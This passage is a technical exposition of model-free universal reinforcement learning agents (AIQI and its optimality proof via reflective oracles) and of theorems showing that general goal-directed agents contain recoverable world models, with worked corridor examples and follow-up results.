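In practical reinforcement learning, this is Monte Carlo control, one of the oldest model-free methods. "Monte Carlo" means that the agent learns from returns it has actually received, where Q-learning uses its own estimate of what the next state is worth. AIQI adds universal prediction, so it can condition on the whole history and doesn't need a state that repeats. (Nothing prevents a return-predictor from simulating an environment internally, but the definition of AIQI doesn't require it.)

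Earlier analyses of model-free methods applied to fewer kinds of environment. Kim and Lee mention Compress and Control, which also predicts returns, but its analysis covers only fully observable Markov decision processes. Optimal Direct Policy Search tries computable policies one after another and keeps the ones that score well, but its guarantee requires an environment that restarts after a limited number of steps.

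### The guarantee and its settings

Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI with suitable settings is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in every environment for which its return-predictors have a grain of truth. This condition is harder to meet for AIQI than for AIXI. The settings for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are as follows.

| Setting | Condition | Value |
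| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration rate $\tau$ | at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 0.001 |
| Levels of return $M$ | at least $10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| Return horizon $H$ | smallest with $\gamma^H \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66 |
| Period $N$ | at least $H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 |

The agent therefore explores at random about once every 1,000 steps, rounds returns down to the nearest thousandth, looks 66 steps ahead, and has 104 predictors.

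AIXI has no such guarantee. Kim and Lee point out that, by Lattimore and Hutter's argument about predictable agents, no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4. The argument doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI never stops exploring at random.

Like the earlier agents that never stop exploring, AIQI is in danger in environments with traps. Suppose there are two actions and one is always fatal. AIQI takes the fatal action at random with probability 0.0005 at each step, so it will probably die within 1,400 steps, even if it knows what the action does. Inq's exploration at least fades over time. Kim and Lee name better exploration as future work.

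### Predictions that become accurate

The proof has four steps, and the first uses a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The theorem applies to a forecaster who gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. With probability one, her forecasts of the entire future, given what has happened so far, converge to the true probabilities. The measure of disagreement is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any single event.

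AIQI's mixture meets the requirement for returns if it includes the true return-predictor, for the same reason that $\xi$ meets the requirement for percepts if it includes the true environment. But the theorem is about forecasts of everything that happens, and AIQI does not forecast percepts.

Kim and Lee avoid this problem with an imaginary process in which the real environment and agent generate the percepts and actions, and AIQI's mixture generates the inserted returns. This process differs from the real one only in its returns. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that the two processes merge, so the mixture's predictions of returns become accurate. The proof uses the environment's true probabilities, but AIQI doesn't need to be given them or to estimate them.

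So far this covers only what the agent is likely to experience. AIXI likewise learned the value of its own policy but not of the actions it rejected. AIQI avoids this limitation by exploring at random. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, every action has a probability of at least 0.0005. If the prediction after some rare action is off by 0.1, that error adds at least $0.0005 \times 0.1 = 0.00005$ to the average error. Since the average error tends to zero, the agent must eventually correct that prediction too. The same argument applies to any series of $k$ actions, even if the agent would normally avoid all of them, but the minimum probability is then $0.0005^k$.

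$N$ has to be larger than $H$ because the proof needs accurate predictions for situations up to 38 steps ahead. The predictor that will be in use 38 steps from now must already have its latest return. That return belongs to the step $104 - 38 = 66$ steps ago, and since $H = 66$, the last reward in that return has just come in. If $N$ were equal to $H$, the argument would cover only the present step.

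### From good predictions to good behaviour

Accurate predictions of $z_t$ give accurate action-values, apart from two small errors. Rounding contributes at most $1/M = 0.001$, and ignoring the rewards after step 66 contributes at most another 0.001. Once the prediction error is negligible, each estimate $\hat{Q}$ is within 0.002 of the true expected return under AIQI's own policy.

If every estimate is within 0.002 of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most 0.004 worse than the one that is best. Kim and Lee allow another $2\tau = 0.002$ for the random actions. The total, 0.006, limits the one-step gap

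$$\delta_1(h_{<t}) = \max_a Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

This gap is what the agent could gain by choosing its present action perfectly and then following its usual policy $\pi$.

A policy can have a small one-step gap at one point and still be poor. For an islander whose policy is to sink once in the water, jumping in is worth nothing, so staying on land is the right choice and the one-step gap there is zero. Yet the islander gets 0.5 when 0.9 is possible. The large gap is in the water, where choosing to swim would gain 1. So to show that an agent is nearly optimal, we need its one-step gap to be small everywhere along the *optimal* path, including places the agent itself would hardly ever go. That is why the first step of the proof had to cover rare actions.

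Kim and Lee then connect the one-step gap to the total gap $\delta_\infty = V^*_\nu - V^\pi_\nu$. For any policy,

$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t}) \le \delta_1(h_{<t}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{e_t}\big[\delta_\infty(h_{<t}a'_te_t)\big]$$

where $a'_t$ is the action for which the optimal policy's value exceeds the agent's by most. The reason is that the optimal policy can be better in only two ways. It can choose a better action now, which $\delta_1$ limits, or it can behave better afterwards, and anything gained afterwards is worth only $\gamma$ times as much.

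The total gap at the next step appears on the right, so we can apply the same inequality to it, and then again to the one after. After $L$ rounds,

$$\delta_\infty(h_{<t}) \le \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_1 \text{ after } l \text{ steps}\big]$$

The unknown total gap that remains at the end of the chain is at most 1, so after discounting it adds at most $\gamma^L$. With $N = 104$ and $H = 66$, the chain has $L = 39$ rounds, so this term is at most $0.9^{39} \approx 0.016$. The one-step gaps add at most $0.006 \times (1 - 0.9^{39})/0.1 \approx 0.059$, and the proof allows up to 0.02 for prediction error. These bounds sum to about 0.095, below the promised 0.1.

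With two actions, a series of 39 actions may have a probability as low as $0.0005^{39}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-129}$. To control the errors on such a path, the proof requires predictions accurate enough that the total variation distance is below about $5 \times 10^{-130}$. The distance will eventually fall that low with probability one, but the theorem doesn't give a time. This threshold comes from the worst case in the proof, and AIQI may behave well much sooner.

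The method also works for other discount functions that shrink at least as fast as some geometric one, because their effective horizon stays bounded. It doesn't cover a discount of $1/k^2$, for which the horizon keeps growing.

The theorem also has a consequence for Bayes-optimality, the one guarantee AIXI has by definition. Over time, a Bayesian observer's weight concentrates on environments that could have produced the history, and in each of these AIQI ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Kim and Lee show that AIQI's value in the mixture $\xi$ therefore ends up within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If AIXI calculated from AIQI's history how well AIQI would do from then on, it would find little room for improvement, even though AIQI never calculates $\xi$.

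### A predictor that must allow for itself

AIXI meets the grain-of-truth condition if its prior gives the true environment positive weight. The environment doesn't depend on that prior, so a class containing every computable environment is large enough if the world is computable. AIQI predicts its own returns, which depend on its policy, and its policy depends on its predictor. The predictor must therefore give positive weight to the consequences of an agent that uses that same predictor.

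Including every computable return-predictor in the class doesn't meet this condition. A mixture over all of them is not computable, so the behaviour of an agent that uses it may not be computable either, and the agent's true return-predictor may be missing from the class. Adding that predictor changes the mixture and therefore the agent's behaviour, so the new true return-predictor may also be missing.

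Game theorists met this problem first, because players who try to predict each other face the same circularity. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that rational players of a repeated game will learn to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each assigns some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) use a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* to illustrate how fragile this condition is. If the class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed date, or until the other player defects, and then defect for ever, the best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer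 be in it.

Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than $p$?", where the program may use random numbers and consult the same oracle.

This seems to lead to a paradox, because a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong in both cases.

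Reflective oracles avoid the paradox because they may answer at random when the true probability is exactly $p$. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed. No other frequency works. For example, if the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle would have to answer no every time.

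Another difficulty is that some programs run forever without producing an output, so their output probabilities add up to less than 1. The oracle's answers assign the missing probability to one output or another, and do so in the same way for every program that queries it. Leike showed that if a class consists of all environments that programs with such an oracle can describe, a Bayes-optimal agent for that class is also a program with that oracle. An environment can therefore contain other agents just as powerful and still belong to the class.

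For AIQI, Kim and Lee fix one reflective oracle and let the class contain every return-predictor whose probabilities a program can estimate using that oracle. A program with the oracle can also estimate the mixture over this class, as well as AIQI's policy, as long as the agent may break ties between actions at random. If the environment is computable, or can at least be estimated with the oracle, then so can the returns that AIQI gets in it. The class therefore contains the true return-predictor, even though that predictor depends on AIQI's policy, which in turn depends on the mixture over the class.

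Random tie-breaking matters for the same reason as in the paradox. With the oracle's help, a program can tell which of two values is larger, but it can't always tell when they are equal. An agent that had to take a particular action in a tie would need to recognise the tie.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, used the same tool to build the class that Self-AIXI had lacked, one that contains Self-AIXI's own policy. They did not resolve the sensible off-policy condition, and noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of classes. Kim and Lee's exploring version doesn't need that condition, so the two results together fill both gaps.

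Reflective oracles can't determine in general whether a program will ever stop. At least one of them is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of approximations that converge to its answers, though the program can't determine how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that different players all consult the same oracle, but they think an oracle is a sensible assumption for a single agent that uses it to reason about itself and its world. AIQI's guarantee doesn't require the environment to contain an oracle.

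When several AIQI agents act in the same world, each is part of the others' environment. If they share an oracle and the world is computable, each eventually does nearly as well as it could against the others, so they approach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Kim and Lee say that a grain of truth is their only assumption and that it is standard in the field. That is fair, but the assumption is more demanding for AIQI than for AIXI, because AIQI's class has to contain the results of AIQI's own behaviour in the world, while AIXI's only has to contain the world. A practical version of AIQI with ordinary return-predictors, such as the one they tested on small games, would normally not satisfy the condition exactly.

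### Data from a clumsy predecessor

AIQI's guarantee applies to histories that AIQI itself produces. Agents often have to learn from experience they didn't generate, such as the logs of an older controller. AIXI's method handles this well because it is self-optimizing wherever any policy can be. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI doesn't have this property, even if we allow a gap of $\varepsilon$.

The counterexample works for any horizon $H$ of at least 2. With $H = 2$, it reduces to a game in which the agent presses one of two buttons, then presses either button again and receives a reward. The game then starts over.

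| First press | Second press | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | Left | 1 |
| Left | Right | 0 |
| Right | Either | 0.2 |

The best policy is to press left every time. But the history comes from a policy that chooses the first button by a coin toss and, if that was left, presses left again only 10% of the time. Under that policy, starting with left yields 0.1 on average and starting with right yields 0.2.

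AIQI learns exactly that. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, so that a reward at the second press adds a quarter of its size to the return at the first. AIQI's estimate is $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$ for starting with left and $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ for starting with right, so if it takes over at the beginning of a game, it will press right except when exploring. With $\tau = 0.01$, it starts with left in only 0.5% of games, so its expected reward in the next game is at most 0.204, although a reward of 1 is possible. Counting only that game, its value is at least $0.25 \times 0.796 = 0.199$ below the optimum, however long the log is.

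The estimates correctly predict returns under the old policy, but they don't account for the better second press AIQI would make. After a first press of left, AIQI estimates a return of 0.5 for pressing left again and 0 for pressing right, so it would press left. Its estimate for the first press, however, is an average of past returns, which include the effects of all the old policy's mistakes at the second press. AIXI would learn from the same log which presses lead to which rewards, and would plan to press left twice.

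The damage lasts only while the old policy chooses the actions. AIQI's exploration gives every finite series of actions a positive probability, so AIQI could have produced any finite log itself, and its guarantee must still hold after such a log. Once AIQI chooses the actions, it will sometimes start with left by chance and almost always press left again, and the returns of nearly 0.25 will eventually change its estimates.

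Q-learning is also model-free, and it would solve this game from the same log, so the example doesn't show that learning from other agents' data requires a model. Q-learning's update uses the *best* entry for the next situation in place of the return that followed. Leaving later games aside, it would value a first press of left at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and a first press of right at 0.05. AIQI's weakness comes from learning from complete returns, which mix the effects of an action with the later choices of whoever was acting. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Kim and Lee listed as future work a universal agent based on temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, and linked this agent to the self-optimizing property.

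## Must an agent that can pursue many goals contain a model?

AIQI pursues only reward, whereas the agent that Richens and colleagues study stays in one environment and accepts many goals. Their proof is a method for calculating the environment's transition probabilities from this agent's choices. Their 2025 conference paper was titled *General agents need world models*, and they later changed "need" to "contain".

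The theorem assumes the environment described earlier, which is finite, fully observed and unchanging, and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and a deterministic policy, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

A basic goal is to reach a set of acceptable states and actions now, at the next step, or eventually. An investigator can chain basic goals in a fixed order and join several chains with "or". For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or clean the rooms in the opposite order and then return. That goal has depth 3, because its longest chain has three basic goals. The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ on every goal up to some depth $n$.

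### Turning a probability into a choice

Consider the corridor with the trapdoor again, but with a slippery floor. A move right from B now reaches C with probability 0.35 and otherwise leaves the runner in B. An investigator who has never seen the corridor wants to find that number. He puts the runner in A and gives it this goal, for some number $k$:

- *either* move left first, and then, in 20 tries at moving right from B, land in C at most $k$ times,
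- *or* move right first, and then, in 20 tries at moving right from B, land in C more than $k$ times.

The first move costs the runner nothing, since there is no deadline and it can always get back to B. The move only places a bet. After that, the runner can't change the odds. It has to walk to B, move right, come back and try again, and each try succeeds with probability 0.35. The number of successes $X$ therefore has a binomial distribution:

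$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{20}{r}\, 0.35^r\, 0.65^{20-r}$$

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Right |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Right |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Left |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Left |

As the investigator raises $k$ from 0, a perfect runner moves right up to $k = 6$ and switches to left at $k = 7$. The investigator divides the switching point by the number of tries and gets 7/20 = 0.35. This answer is exact partly by luck. A perfect runner switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the mean, so with 20 tries the estimate could be off by up to 0.05.

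The investigator needs to see only the first move. He can find the switch in five questions by halving the range of $k$ each time instead of trying every value. Repeating this for each combination of state, move and next state gives him the whole transition function, which has 32 entries for the three cells and the exit.

### How much an imperfect agent can hide

A runner with a failure rate of $\delta$ may place the worse bet if its chance of winning is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the better one. The two chances add up to 1, so it may do this only if the worse bet wins with probability at least

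$$\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}$$

For $\delta = 0.2$ the limit is 0.444. The worse bet wins with probability 0.417 at $k = 6$ and 0.399 at $k = 7$, both below the limit, so the runner must choose correctly both times and the investigator still estimates 0.35. For $\delta = 0.5$ the limit is 0.333. The runner may now choose either bet at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ but must still choose correctly at $k = 5$ and $k = 8$, so the estimate is between 0.30 and 0.40.

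To get a bound for every case, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean. If the true probability is $p$, the number of tries is $m$ and the switch comes at $k^*$, then

$$|k^* - mp| \le \sqrt{\frac{mp(1-p)}{1-\delta}}$$

Each try takes two sub-goals and the first move takes one, so $m$ tries need goals of depth $n = 2m+1$. Dividing by $m$ and substituting gives the theorem's error bound for the estimate $\hat{p} = k^*/m$:

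$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is about 0.17 at depth 20 and 0.05 at depth 200. The 20 tries in the example require depth 41, where the bound is 0.12, but the actual error in the example was zero. When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$.

This bound depends more on depth than on the agent's skill. At depth 20, a perfect agent would lower it only from 0.17 to 0.155. At depth 200, the investigator can recover a model to within 0.15 even from an agent whose chance of success is a tenth of the best possible.

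### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of a short-sighted agent can reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. Their agent is perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", and has no other goals. For this, it only needs to know which action is most likely to lead to one of the named states.

Imagine a second corridor where, on 99% of steps, a gust of wind carries the runner to C whatever it does, and on the remaining 1% the slippery floor works as before. Moving right from B now leads to C with probability $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.35 = 0.9935$. In a third corridor the gust carries the runner to A, and the same move leads to C with probability 0.0035. The wind adds equally to the chances of both moves, so for every one-step goal the better move is the same in all three corridors. A runner with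 the same policy is perfect in each of them, and its choices cannot tell the investigator whether the probability is 0.0035, 0.35 or 0.9935. (Richens and colleagues' own proof uses environments where all actions have the same effect.)

A one-step goal only lets the investigator compare one action with another, because the move that would place the agent's bet is also its only attempt. Longer goals separate the bet from the attempt, so he can compare a probability with a number he chooses. The regulator that always closed the shutters, in the discussion of the good regulator theorem, also looked only one step ahead.

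But long goals alone don't require a model. Suppose a runner follows an endless list of moves drawn up beforehand by tossing a coin. It will complete any chain of "eventually" goals, such as "reach C, then A, then the exit", with probability one, even if the chain contains a thousand goals and the runner doesn't know where its moves lead. The runner can always try again, whereas the investigator's goals can fail permanently because each try must lead to a particular result at the *next* step.

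### Recovering models from trained agents

The goal "at most 6 of 20" is an "or" over 60,460 chains, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. In their experiment, Richens and colleagues used simpler goals that offer the agent just two chains, one all successes and the other all failures.

For example, the runner might have to choose between 20 failures in a row and $r$ successes in a row. With $p = 0.35$, eight successes have a probability of 0.000225, nine have a probability of 0.000079, and 20 failures have a probability of 0.000181. A perfect runner therefore prefers the successes up to $r = 8$ and the failures from $r = 9$. The investigator takes the midpoint, 8.5, solves $p^{8.5} = (1-p)^{20}$, and gets $p \approx 0.356$. Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that goals with only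 two chains are enough for a theorem of this kind, with an error that shrinks as $\log n / n$.

The experiment used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, and Richens and colleagues trained ten agents for each amount. They then recovered a model from each agent's choices alone. These are the average errors of the recovered probabilities:

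| Steps of training data | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Agents with more training could handle deeper goals before their average failure rate passed a given level, and the error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth. For any one agent, however, testing it on deeper goals stopped reducing the error after about depth 100. This makes sense because the tests reveal only what the agent has learned about its environment, and an agent with 500 steps of experience has not learned much.

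Every agent failed completely on some goals ($\delta = 1$) at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, yet the method still worked. A very small mistake can cause complete failure on such goals. Suppose a runner estimates the probability of success at 0.36 when it is really 0.35, and must choose between 200 failures in a row and 87 successes in a row. It picks the successes, which are about 180 times less likely than the failures, so its failure rate on that goal is over 99%.

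Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low *average* failure rate on the investigator's goals. Part of his error bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries. Another part is proportional to the average failure rate, and asking deeper questions doesn't reduce that part.

The agents in the experiment were all model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its data and used the estimates to plan. The recovery method had no access to those estimates, so the experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model from imperfect behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

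### Are the goals too convenient?

The investigator's goals are bets on transition probabilities, so it may seem unsurprising that an agent that bets well must know those probabilities. Cifuentes points out that each goal depends on the environment through a single probability, and that the agent needs only arithmetic to choose between the two bets. It doesn't need to know how to get from one state to another, because with no deadline it can wander at random between tries and still complete every try. Cifuentes suspects that penalizing slowness could make his own version of the theorem false.

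This objection doesn't affect the proof, but it limits which agents the theorem covers. A delivery robot might excel at thousands of errands even if none of them depends on whether a certain door sticks 35% or 45% of the time. If its only alternative to that door is a detour that works half the time, its choice shows only whether it expects the door to stick more or less than half the time. The robot would have to face many decisions with different thresholds before its choices revealed the exact figure, just as the gardener had to face many possible costs before her note had to contain the exact chance of frost.

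Richens and colleagues assume competence at every goal up to a given depth, but they stress that their proof uses only a few simple goals for each transition. They think many other sets of tasks would also suffice, and leave finding them to future research. The result would be stronger if some of those sets resembled ordinary work. At present, the theorem applies to agents general enough to accept the kind of bets used in the proof along with all the other goals.

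Because failure is measured relative to the best possible chance of success, a wrong choice on a two-chain goal can also produce a high failure rate while barely lowering the chance of success. In the example with 20 failures, the runner chooses between a task that succeeds about once in 4,400 attempts and one that succeeds about once in 5,500. Choosing wrongly gives it a failure rate of about 20% but lowers its chance of success by only 0.00004. Designers who cared about absolute performance would have little reason to make an agent get this right.

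### Can any real agent be competent enough?

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, dispute the assumption of uniform competence. They prove that if an agent is deterministic, imperfect and chooses its action from the current state and goal alone, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They conclude that looking for guarantees over all goals is futile.

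That conclusion seems too strong, because their proposition covers only agents without memory. Such an agent can't carry out "move right from B, and later move left from B", since for a given goal it always makes the same move in B. Richens and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history for this reason. An agent with memory can be perfect on most goals and slightly worse on a few, in which case a single failure rate holds at every depth.

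For real agents, a more serious problem is that small errors compound. Suppose an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to complete each sub-goal. At depth 200 its relative chance of success is $0.99^{200} = 0.13$, which is a failure rate of 0.87. For a transition probability of 0.35, the theorem's error bound then reaches its lowest value, 0.11, at a depth of about 100 and gets worse beyond that. (The agent's bets may still be good, since placing one takes only a single move, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.)

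Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's model one transition at a time. They have the agent choose between two goals, "exactly $r$ successes" and "exactly $r+1$", in $n$ tries at the transition. If the transition's probability is $p = 0.35$ and $n = 20$, an optimal agent chooses seven successes over six or eight, which gives an estimate of $7.5/21 = 0.357$. If the agent has a low failure rate $\delta$ on the goals that test a particular transition, the error for that transition is at most on the order of $1/n$ plus $\delta$, however badly the agent does elsewhere.

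One test of this method used a maze with 625 states and an agent that planned with an incomplete model. With a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. To certify the agent at a transition, the examiner must already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method can audit an agent in a familiar environment but can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar one.

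*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) also narrows the assumption. Under its theorem, an agent that reliably achieves a limited set of intended results must encode a partial model, which covers the actions relevant to those results. The error again scales as one over the square root of the depth.

Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone cannot show whether a recovered model is true. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. For instance, a runner that wrongly believes the floor works 10% of the time will switch its bets at $k = 2$. An investigator who sees only the bets will calculate 0.10 and cannot tell that the true figure is 0.35. Richens and colleagues similarly note that if we assume only that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model,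 their algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is right. To conclude that the recovered numbers are true, we must also know that the agent is competent in the real environment.

### Rare and irreversible events

Even a perfect agent's choices may not reveal whether a rare transition is possible. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling each time it takes a certain step, and the investigator sets goals with 99 tries, which have depth 199. The chance of no falls is $0.999^{99} = 0.91$, so the robot bets on no falls and the investigator estimates the probability as zero. A perfect robot would place the same bets for any probability below about 0.7%, including zero. To tell 0.1% from zero, the investigator would need goals with at least 693 tries, which have a depth of at least 1,387.

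The absolute error is tiny, and the theorem does not guarantee a smaller one. But a robot that takes the step 10,000 times a day will fall about ten times, even though the model recovered from its policy includes no falls.

If a fall destroys the robot, the theorem doesn't apply, because the robot can't return for another try. The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes the traps that made exploration dangerous for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq. An agent that cares about survival needs to understand these irreversible transitions most of all, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

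### Information without use

The theorem has a clear advantage over the good regulator theorem and related, looser results because the investigator needs to know only the names of the states and actions, so the numbers he calculates must come from the agent. Virgo and colleagues' observer had to know the environment's dynamics before attributing a belief to the doorstop.

That doesn't mean the agent stores or uses those numbers. For the corridor's 32 transition probabilities, the bets with 20 tries come to 640 questions. A runner could answer them all from a list of 640 entries, each "left" or "right", without representing any probability. It is therefore more accurate to say that the agent contains a model than that it needs one.

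The method can also miss what an agent knows about its environment if the agent plans badly, because its choices may not reflect its knowledge. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probing the agent's internal activations might succeed in such cases.

Everything here depends on the variety of goals. A forum post, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, works out what an investigator could learn from an agent with a single reward function. Its authors assume that the investigator starts with no idea of the dynamics, treating all possible transition functions as equally likely, and then sees a deterministic policy that is optimal for some reward over states. For almost every environment exactly one such policy is optimal, and each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. If there are $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the policy therefore reveals

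$$|S| \log_2 |A| \text{ bits}$$

The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, and for both discounted and average rewards. In the runner's case, the information is one bit per state, which identifies the better of two moves. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one in the experiment, has up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and an optimal policy for a single reward reveals only 46 bits about them in total. Finding such information in an agent's actions is still, according to the post, "a long way from demonstrating" that anything inside the agent deserves to be called a world model.

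## Does that result hold with chance, hidden states and changed environments?

Richens and colleagues recover a model from an agent that never acts at random, sees the full state of an unchanging environment, and is competent at every goal up to some depth. But many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, most see only part of their surroundings, and nearly all encounter conditions that differ from those they trained in.

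### Agents that hedge their bets

In the slippery corridor, the investigator worked out that moving right from B succeeds 35% of the time by watching which of two bets the runner placed. But a runner could instead toss a coin to choose between the bets. The chances of winning the two bets add up to 1, so this runner wins half the time, whatever the transition probability is. A perfect runner wins at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these bets is never above one half. An agent with $\delta = 1/2$ may therefore toss a coin every time and reveal nothing about the transition probability.

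Cifuentes proves that the method still works for any failure rate below one half. A runner may toss a coin only if one half is at least $1-\delta$ times the better bet's chance of winning, which means that this chance can be at most

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}$$

For $\delta = 0.2$ the limit is 0.625. With 20 tries, the better bet's chance is above that limit at $k = 5$ and $k = 8$ but below it at 6 and 7. The runner may favour either bet at 6 and 7, so the investigator's estimate lies between 0.30 and 0.40. With the same failure rate, a runner that never randomised gave him exactly 0.35. He also needs to see the runner's probabilities or ask each question many times.

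The error bound still shrinks as one over the square root of the number of tries, but it grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches one half. For 20 tries and $\delta = 0.2$, it is 0.23, about twice the bound for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes finds the larger bound natural, since randomized methods often require less understanding. For example, a fast randomized test for prime numbers relies on simpler number theory than the efficient deterministic test.

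His other refinement, which uses goals with only two chains, holds only for deterministic agents. It requires much less competence, because the number of two-chain goals grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. For a perfect agent, the error after $n$ tries is at most $2\ln(n+1)/n$. This bound shrinks faster than the original theorem's, but it is tighter only for very long goals. At 200 tries it is 0.053, compared with 0.034 from the original theorem in the corridor. At 20,000 tries it is 0.001, compared with 0.0034.

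### A model from a blindfolded runner

Suppose the runner wears a blindfold, so that every cell seems the same to it. Cifuentes proves that if it is still competent at the same goals, the error bound doesn't change, even though one would expect its behaviour to reveal less about the corridor.

A runner with no deadline can place its bet and then wander at random. Even blindfolded, it will eventually have moved right from B 20 times, though it won't know when. Sight therefore gives it no advantage. To have a low failure rate, a blindfolded runner must bet as well as a sighted one, so the investigator can calculate the same number from its bets.

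This is odd, because the runner couldn't have learned that number from anything it senses, and it can't find out afterwards whether it won. A designer would have had to build the number in, which the theorem allows.

The oddity arises because the goals refer to the true cells. If goals may refer only to what the agent observes and does, the blindfolded runner's goals can concern only its own moves and one blank observation. The same policy is best whether moving right from B works 35% or 90% of the time, so the investigator learns nothing about the floor. Most agents see part of their environment, and Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an investigator could recover from them.

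Two environments may work differently inside and yet give every observation the same probability under every course of action. An investigator cannot tell such environments apart using goals about observations. At best, the investigator could recover the agent's predictions of what it will observe, which is the predictive state.

### Bets on what the agent will observe

Nayebi builds a theory around such predictions. In one of his tests, the agent bets on whether a particular event will occur in the observations that follow a fixed series of actions. The actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if the bet was right.

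For an example, take the corridor with the lever in cell A. Suppose the lever is unreliable, so the exit is open with probability 0.9 if the runner has pulled it and 0.2 if it hasn't. The runner is in C, has pulled the lever, and must bet on whether the exit will open when it moves right. Always betting "yes" wins 90% of the time. A runner that bets "no" a quarter of the time wins with probability

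$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

so its failure rate is $1 - 0.70/0.90 = 0.22$. In general, if the event has probability $p$, its margin is $m = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, and an agent that makes the wrong bet with probability $w$ has a failure rate of

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Here $m = 0.4$, and the formula again gives $0.25 \times 1.6/1.8 = 0.22$. The formula also works in reverse, so if we know only that the runner's failure rate on this bet is at most 0.05, we can conclude that it bets "no" at most 5.6% of the time.

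The formula gives almost no information about events that are close to a coin toss. If the exit opened with probability 0.51, a runner that always bet wrongly would have a failure rate of only 0.04. Nayebi's theorem therefore covers only bets above some chosen margin, but it has the advantage of requiring a low failure rate only on average over all the tests. If that average is 0.05, wrong bets with a margin of at least 0.25 can make up no more than 7.5% of all bets.

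The same calculation shows that a runner with a low enough failure rate must remember the lever. A runner whose memory in C is the same whether or not it has pulled the lever has to bet the same way in both cases. Its best strategy is to always bet "yes", which is correct if it has pulled the lever but has a failure rate of 0.75 if it hasn't. If both cases are equally common, the average failure rate is 0.375. Any runner that does better must have different memories in the two cases, at least some of the time. If only one test in ten concerned the exit, this threshold would be 0.0375, so a runner with an average failure rate of 0.03 would still need to remember the lever.

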